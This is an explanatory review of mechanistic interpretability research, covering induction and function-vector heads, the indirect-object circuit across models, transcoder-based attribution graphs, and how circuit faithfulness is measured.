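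For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 snapshots of training. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time, but a common cause could explain both. For instance, models may learn at this point to compose layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful heads. Larger models have room for more of these other heads.

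The 13-billion-parameter model also contained heads that copy random sequences and perform more abstract tasks. One attends to the corresponding words in another language when the model translates. Another puts about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented labelling task. These cases make the hypothesis plausible, but they cover only a few tasks and the researchers chose them by hand.

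### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model solves a new example. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output represents the task itself, such as "name the capital of this country".

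To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts. A head scores highly if this replacement makes the right answer more likely.

In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% by both function-vector score and induction score. In the rest, the two top groups overlapped by only 5–15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar mixture in GPT-J, where some of the influential heads behave like induction heads on random tokens and others do not. Ablating induction heads can therefore hurt few-shot learning just because some of them are also function-vector heads.

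Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The two types mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

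Olsson and colleagues instead measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. On this measure, induction heads had a larger effect than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though this advantage shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from their different definitions of "in-context learning". The few-shot comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them by their effect on few-shot tasks and chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. Testing the heads on different tasks from those used to choose them reduces this bias but does not remove it.

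In the Pythia family of open models, induction heads formed after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many heads began as induction heads and became function-vector heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, which use a simpler mechanism, help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Induction heads also appear in large models, but someone who had studied only the smallest model would overestimate their role in few-shot learning.

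### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a full language model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the station, Tom gave a ticket to". The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the other one in 99.3% of such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits.

The researchers behind *Interpretability in the Wild* worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing its effect on other heads. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144 in the model, and sorted them into seven classes:

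| Class | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The token after the first "Tom" | Record that "Tom" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "Tom" | Attend to the first "Tom" and record its position |
| Induction heads | The second "Tom" | Attend to the token after the first "Tom" and supply similar information |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | Read that information from the second "Tom" and steer the name-mover heads away from "Tom" |
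| Name-mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Anna" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | The final "to" | Attend to "Anna" and lower its logit |
| Backup name-mover heads | The final "to" | Take over if the name-mover heads are ablated |

Together they carry out a simple algorithm: find the repeated name and predict the other one.

All three kinds of composition occur in this circuit. Previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads, induction and duplicate-token heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads affect the queries of the name-mover heads. V-composition therefore matters, unlike in the framework's two-layer model. The induction heads attend where an induction head should, but the circuit uses their output to locate the repeated name rather than to predict the next token. Finding a familiar type of head in a new model therefore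 doesn't establish what the head does there.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced every head outside it with its average output on sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class of them. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 logits apart, almost as much as the model's original preference for the right name. Something outside the circuit evidently affects the output once those heads are gone.

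Backup heads create a similar problem. Ablating all the name-mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 logits of the full model, which was closer than the 26-head circuit. But the smaller circuit did worse when the researchers removed more heads.

Knowing the circuit helped predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, also repeating the indirect object, "Anna", should cause errors. Adding a sentence with a second mention of the indirect object raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one with another mention of the subject lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

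The account also leaves out the MLP layers, which ran normally throughout. Ablating a single MLP layer usually did little harm, but when the researchers ablated all but the first together, the model could not do the task. The 26 heads are thus part of a mechanism that the researchers did not fully trace.

### A two-head solution to a simpler task

A much smaller model can solve a simplified version of the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (October 2025), Adhikari trained models on sequences of only three names, such as "Anna Tom Tom", between a start token and an end token. A model with one layer, two attention heads and an eight-dimensional residual stream got every sequence right. With only one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about one half.

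Roughly, one of the two heads raises the logits of both names, and the other raises the logit of the right name and lowers that of the wrong one. If the first adds (1, 1) to the logits of "Anna" and "Tom" and the second adds (1, −1), the total is (2, 0). The second head has to attend differently depending on which name is repeated, so a fixed set of skip-trigrams could not do this, as Shlegeris's counterexample showed.

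Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a task requires because those models must do many other things. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ. The small model's task had only 60 possible sequences, all of which appeared in every training batch, and the names were always in the same positions, so perfect accuracy does not show that the model learned a general rule. GPT-2 has to find the names in sentences of varying length and wording, so some of its extra heads may do work that the small model's task does not require.

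Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%. Removing it from the values cut accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the keys cut accuracy by 27%. The circuit in GPT-2 also depends on Q- and V-composition, but there they connect many more heads.

### The same algorithm in larger Pythia models

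Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. They measured performance in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those with up to 2.8 billion. They tested the indirect-object algorithm in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

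For each step of the algorithm, they ablated the heads that should perform it and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute to the step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly steady during training and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the algorithm transfers to larger models in the same family, though at a ratio of 50%, other heads could account for much of the effect.

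Most component types also transferred, with some differences. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, unlike those in the larger models. Heads that suppress names the model already predicts make the right answer less likely in GPT-2, but similar heads in Pythia make it more likely by suppressing the wrong name.

The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head abruptly stopped moving names after about 30 billion tokens of training, but the model's performance held up because other heads compensated. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size on the indirect-object task. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and that all their models share an architecture and training setup.

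### Retrained models and other families

Even models with the same architecture do not always learn the same heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained models of up to GPT-2 small's size from different random starting weights. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches fell from 1.0 in an early layer to about 0.70 in a middle one. The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads did. Training with AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, made the heads more consistent.

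A type of head can still appear very consistently across models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that three small models each had exactly one head with an extreme preference for the previous token, though it was in a different layer in each (layers 6, 3 and 5).

Comparisons between families give less consistent results. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the indirect-object heads in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated them as a group, and compared the effect with that of random heads in the same layers. A different type mattered most in each model:

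| Model | Accuracy | Most important type | Change when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | Previous-token heads | −82 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | S-inhibition heads | −32 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | Name-mover heads | −18 points |

Ablating the name-mover heads in Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points. This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found such heads at work in both smaller and larger Pythia models. But backup heads could hide the name movers' importance, as they do in GPT-2 small. When Xu ablated the name-mover and S-inhibition heads of Pythia 1B together, the model came to prefer the wrong name. The results therefore show that the models depend on these heads to different degrees, but not that they use different algorithms. The setup is also a reason for caution, because GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time in Xu's test, compared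 with 99.3% in the original study.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the type of attention matters more than model size. Pythia gives each head its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 shares them among groups of heads. To remove 80% of the preference for the right name, Venkatesh had to ablate two to five heads in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but only one in Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion. On induction, the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 ablations, while the Qwen models needed two to six.

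Calling that one head the circuit would be a mistake. In the two larger Qwen models, it is in the first attention layer, where it can read only embeddings. Ablating a first-layer head also destroyed these models' ability to recall facts. Ablating a head that supplies basic information to many later computations would produce both results, even if the head performed neither task. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the model families differ in training data as well as architecture.

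The circuit researchers find can even depend on word order within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a circuit from Qwen2.5-7B that scored 0.87 on sentences with the indirect object first, like the one about Anna and Tom, but 0.54 with the first two names swapped. A circuit found on the second kind of sentence scored above 0.9 on both. Another method of finding circuits produced a much smaller difference.

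Researchers can avoid the problem of unstable heads by comparing the information that models use. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for small sets of directions in the activations that are both necessary and sufficient for a task. Six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, use such directions at two sites to do the indirect-object task. A linear map describes how the information changes from one site to the other, and a map from one model family also works in others.

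This is the broadest evidence that different models share an algorithm for this task. It reveals little about their components, since many arrangements of heads could implement the same map. Some similarity is also unavoidable, because any model that solves the task must keep track of which name is repeated.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Small models cannot do some tasks, so researchers have to look for the circuits behind those tasks in large models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with a letter. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard benchmark, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The study covered only how Chinchilla gets from the answer's text to its letter, not how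 it finds the right answer.

They held the final normalisation fixed and measured each component's direct contribution to the logits. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. Copying these 45 components' activations from a prompt with a different correct answer transferred most of the model's performance on that prompt.

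The heads fell into four rough groups. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. A second group attends about equally to all the letters, a third attends mainly to one fixed letter, and "amplification" heads seem to strengthen information that is already present. Tracing further back, the researchers found "content gatherer" heads, which bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct-letter heads use this information in their queries, so Q-composition has a similar role here and in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit.

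Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads represent. They hypothesized that both encode "item number N in a list", so that a query for the third item, for example, matches the key at "C". They could reduce the relevant queries and keys to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance. That does not show that the heads use an abstract representation of list position, because the differences between any four fixed keys fit into three dimensions.

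Altered prompts were a better test. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introduction made no significant difference. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads hardly attended to the labels. The heads therefore seem to combine a partly general representation of list position with something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers found heads that matter in a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but their description of what those heads compute held only for prompts similar to the original ones.

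## How well do replacement models explain large language models?

Circuits made of attention heads, like the one for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, don't explain the MLP layers, which are left running normally. To trace paths through those layers, researchers replace them with simpler networks and study this replacement model. How well their findings apply to the original model depends on how similarly the two models compute.

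### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. If the layer reads the vector $x$ and outputs $y$, the transcoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets all but a few features to zero. Training makes $\hat{y}$ as close to $y$ as possible. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes along another, just as a neuron does in a classical MLP layer. Researchers hope that the features are easier to interpret than the neurons.

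In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}.$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations, because several layers of a model often amplify the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The shorter explanation also hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features in successive layers reinforce each other.

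Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its prediction on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Replace the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction.
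2. Run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and hold them fixed in the replacement model.
3. At each layer and position, add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. With these error terms, the replacement model's activations and logits exactly match the original's on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each token, active feature and error term contributes directly to each later feature and to the logits. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
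5. Remove the parts with little influence on the prediction. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

The fourth step uses path expansion. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} v_t^\top \Big(\sum_{p} \pi_p\Big)\, d_s^{\ell},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $v_t$ is the direction the target reads. The inner sum runs over all paths $p$ from that layer to the target. Each $\pi_p$ is a product with one factor per layer: the identity if the path stays in the residual stream, or $A^h_{ij} W_{OV}^h$ if it passes through head $h$. The frozen divisors rescale these factors.

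Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4, and a head with an attention weight of 0.5 carries the feature's output to the end of the prompt. If each unit the head moves adds 1.5 to the input of a "Texas" feature there, the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3. A feature's total input is the sum of all the edges into it, and the feature is active only if that total exceeds a threshold.

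No path runs through an MLP layer. A route that reaches one ends at a feature, and a new edge starts from there. The other idealisations of the original framework return in a modified form:

| Part of the model | Original framework | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Frozen for path analysis, with QK circuits studied separately | Frozen, with QK circuits left out |
| Layer normalisation | Left out | Divisors frozen at their values on the prompt |
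| MLP layers | Left out | Sparse features plus error terms |
| Scope of the equations | All inputs | One prompt |

The exact match in the third step doesn't show that the transcoder is any good. A transcoder that always output zero would also produce an exact match because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the error terms absorb everything the transcoder misses.

The graph also shows only active features, so it does not normally show why other features stayed off. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features that mean "can't answer", and a researcher needs to know this to explain why the model answered.

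### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or first work out that the state is Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the answer and found both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". Direct edges also link "Dallas" to "Austin".

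The researchers grouped related features by hand before testing the graph. This grouping is necessary because transcoders often split one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by changing the features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

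They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original answer came from this step and how much from a memorised link. Some swaps with places other than US states also worked, but required stronger activation.

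The graphs can fail to predict the exact result of an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by using one path to estimate the sum and another to compute its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91.

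### How much do the graphs capture?

The hardest test is to run the replacement model without the error terms or the saved attention patterns. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the result. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for this model's transcoder and 21.7% for Haiku's.

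Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from error terms. Both convert each node's incoming edges to positive shares that add up to one. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

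Suppose the answer gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error term, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The completeness score is higher, at (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6 ≈ 0.56, because it gives credit for partly explained steps.

In one example graph for the 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61, so errors supplied 39% of the influence on the answer. The completeness score was 0.80. With ordinary transcoders, the same prompt had a replacement score of 0.37 and a completeness score of 0.78.

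Researchers have since trained cross-layer transcoders for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models seem harder to reconstruct. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained a transcoder for Qwen3-8B that left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. When they gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Letting the number vary by layer lowered that share by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. These gaps matter because middle layers tend to contain the more abstract features.

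Errors can also dominate on unusual text. Haiku refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had disguised with odd spelling and capitalisation. Almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

To check the edges, they ablated features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs implied. The correlation was 0.72. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the interventions hold the attention patterns fixed and a feature's direct effect on another follows from the same weights that define the edge, so effects through longer chains of features are a better test.

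The researchers therefore also made the same changes to the activations of the original model and of the replacement model with error terms. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over the following layers, so a graph is more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is subjective, and the examples they published are among the successes.

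### Right outputs, wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data may compute its outputs differently from the layer it replaces. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_i) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

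A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made about 5% of the inputs identical copies of a vector $p$, which has a 1 in each of its first three entries and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an additional feature for this input:

$$p \cdot \operatorname{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b).$$

The original layer has no special mechanism for $p$. But the training penalty is lower when fewer features are active, and the new feature handles $p$ by itself, while the faithful solution needs three features.

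With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorising feature gives the correct output (1, 1, 1) for the first three entries of $p$. If we lower the first entry to 0.9, the original layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An explanation based on this feature would wrongly imply that each output depends on all three inputs.

The difference appears in the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. For these three entries, the two Jacobians are

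$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

When Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that the Jacobians should match perfectly in a language model. If neurons share features, the model's own Jacobian should contain side effects that an explanation ought to leave out.

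Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. Suppose one layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the next computes whether both are true. A cross-layer feature can read the original inputs and write the final answer to the second layer's output. The graph then shows one step where the model takes two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates such shortcuts in a toy model with a known mechanism. The training objective can encourage them because it penalizes activating a second feature more than it penalizes having an active feature write to more layers. A missing intermediate step in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skips it.

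### Explaining where heads attend

Freezing attention leaves out why a head attends to a particular token, which is sometimes the most important part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original kind of graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not the matching step that makes induction work, which the 2021 framework could explain in a two-layer model.

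Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored this step by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features with activations $a_m$ and directions $u_m$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ then becomes

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m^{(i)} a_n^{(j)}\; u_m^\top W_{QK}\, u_n + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

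Each term in the sum shows how much one feature at the attending token and one at the attended token raise or lower the score. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". This is K-composition, as in the framework's induction heads, but the heads match on a more abstract category instead of an identical token. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the important heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

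The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism in Haiku. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they clash. Replacing "yellow" features with a "red" feature in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model did not clearly compute the fruit's colour and compare it with "yellow". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

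This explains a head's attention scores, but not how tokens compete for attention in the softmax. Switching from transcoders to sparse autoencoders also means that the traced effects through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. On a multiple-choice question, the researchers found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature, but error terms prevented them from tracing how the model had identified the correct answer.

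Other researchers have tried to simplify the problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small subspaces where query and key features align to produce high attention scores. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of the attention-based influence between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in this model than in ordinary GPT-2. As with removing layer normalisation, the simpler explanation applies to the altered model rather than the original.

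### Planning in open models

After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit", which rhymes with "grab it", were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the next line. Lindsey and colleagues activated features for a different final word in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

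In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for similar planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using ordinary transcoders. In one task, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. The graphs contained features for "accountant" that activated features for "say a/an".

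When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero, the correct article became less likely in the "an" examples. Multiplying the features' activations by five often helped when a model had failed, while doing the same to randomly chosen features did not. These interventions had much less effect when the other features were held fixed, so the planning features work partly through later features. This is evidence for a chain of steps, which testing single edges could not provide.

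The larger models also completed more than half of the rhyming couplets correctly, but unlike Haiku, they seldom planned far ahead. Although the transcoders may have missed some planning features, the result is a reason not to assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in another.

### Are transcoder features just neurons?

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave much better replacement models than a simpler method, which keeps a layer's strongest neurons and sets the rest to zero. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) confirmed this on Gemma 3 4B, then added a trained linear correction to the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did but still reconstructed the activations less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the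 researchers trained the correction partly to match those predictions.

They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these features typically accounted for around half of all feature activations. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original MLP layer had a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone gave the same similarity, and the remaining features alone gave about 0.05.

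The other features also depended more on chance. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random starts, shared only about 22,000 features. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. This casts doubt on graphs that rely on the remaining features, even when those features have clear meanings. Many of them respond to specific two-word phrases, which single neurons rarely do, but the researchers are unsure whether the original model represents these features.

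However, the Jacobian test covers only small changes to a layer's input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the other features predict the effects of larger interventions, such as replacing Texas with California.

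## How can a circuit be tested when the true one is unknown?

Researchers test a proposed circuit mainly by ablation. They usually check whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour, whether it leaves anything out, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The results depend on the kind of ablation, and more than one circuit can pass these tests.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

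Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and the researcher ablates everything else. Let $M$ be the full model and $\varnothing$ a circuit with nothing in it. Arora and colleagues use a normalised score:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by 3.5 in the full model, 2.9 in the circuit alone, and 0.5 in the fully ablated model. Subtracting the ablated model's 0.5 from the other two values gives the circuit a faithfulness of 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. Without this subtraction, the circuit would score 0.83, and an empty circuit would score 0.14 instead of 0. *Interpretability in the Wild* does not subtract this baseline. It reports 87% for the indirect-object circuit because the circuit's logit difference differs by 0.46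 from the full model's 3.56.

The score can exceed 1, for example when a circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in a small Pythia model. Such a circuit does the task better than the model, so it is a poor description of the model. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, avoids scores above 1 by comparing the probabilities of all next tokens:

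$$f = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}}.$$

KL measures how far the circuit's probabilities are from the model's and is never negative. $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the KL for the empty circuit.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of a mechanism. Suppose a model computes an answer by two identical routes, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them has perfect faithfulness. *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore adds the criterion of completeness: the circuit and the model should remain alike when the researcher removes the same components from both. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit,

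$$\lvert m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small. If $K$ is the first route, the circuit is now empty, but the model still answers by the second.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so nobody checks them all. Arora and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit and check that the rest of the model fails. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the same shortcut, because testing too few sets may give unreliable results. But the shortcut can miss backup heads. Suppose a final head writes the answer if either of two earlier heads, A or B, sends it a signal. The proposed circuit contains only A and the final head. The circuit works alone, and the rest of the model fails without the final head, so the circuit passes. Removing only A would reveal that B is missing, because the circuit would fail while the full model still worked.

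The third criterion, minimality, requires every component to make a difference, at least after some others are removed. The qualification is needed for cases like the model with two routes, where removing one route changes nothing while the other remains. Every head in the indirect-object circuit passed this test, but the threshold was only 1% of the full model's logit difference.

### How the ablation changes the score

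To measure faithfulness, a researcher must choose which units to ablate, at which token positions, and what to replace them with. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit. The original researchers had described it as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller's team instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. Using activations from another sentence ("resample ablation") instead of an average generally lowered the scores. Ablating at every token position, rather than sparing the circuit's heads at the positions where they are supposed to act, also lowered them.

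Even the order of averaging changes a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 / 3.25 = 77%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 67% and 200%, which average to 133%. The original study used the first method. Miller and colleagues found some scores in the tens of thousands of percent on individual prompts, so a reasonable average can hide large errors in both directions.

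Some of these choices change what the circuit must do. The sentences used for mean ablation all require a name at the end, so the average activations preserve the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to choose the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

This ambiguity remains even when researchers know the model's algorithm. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits appeared to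 fail on this model because they used resample ablation, while the "true" circuit assumed zero ablation. Once the "true" circuit also assumed resample ablation, and two of the methods were adapted to score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

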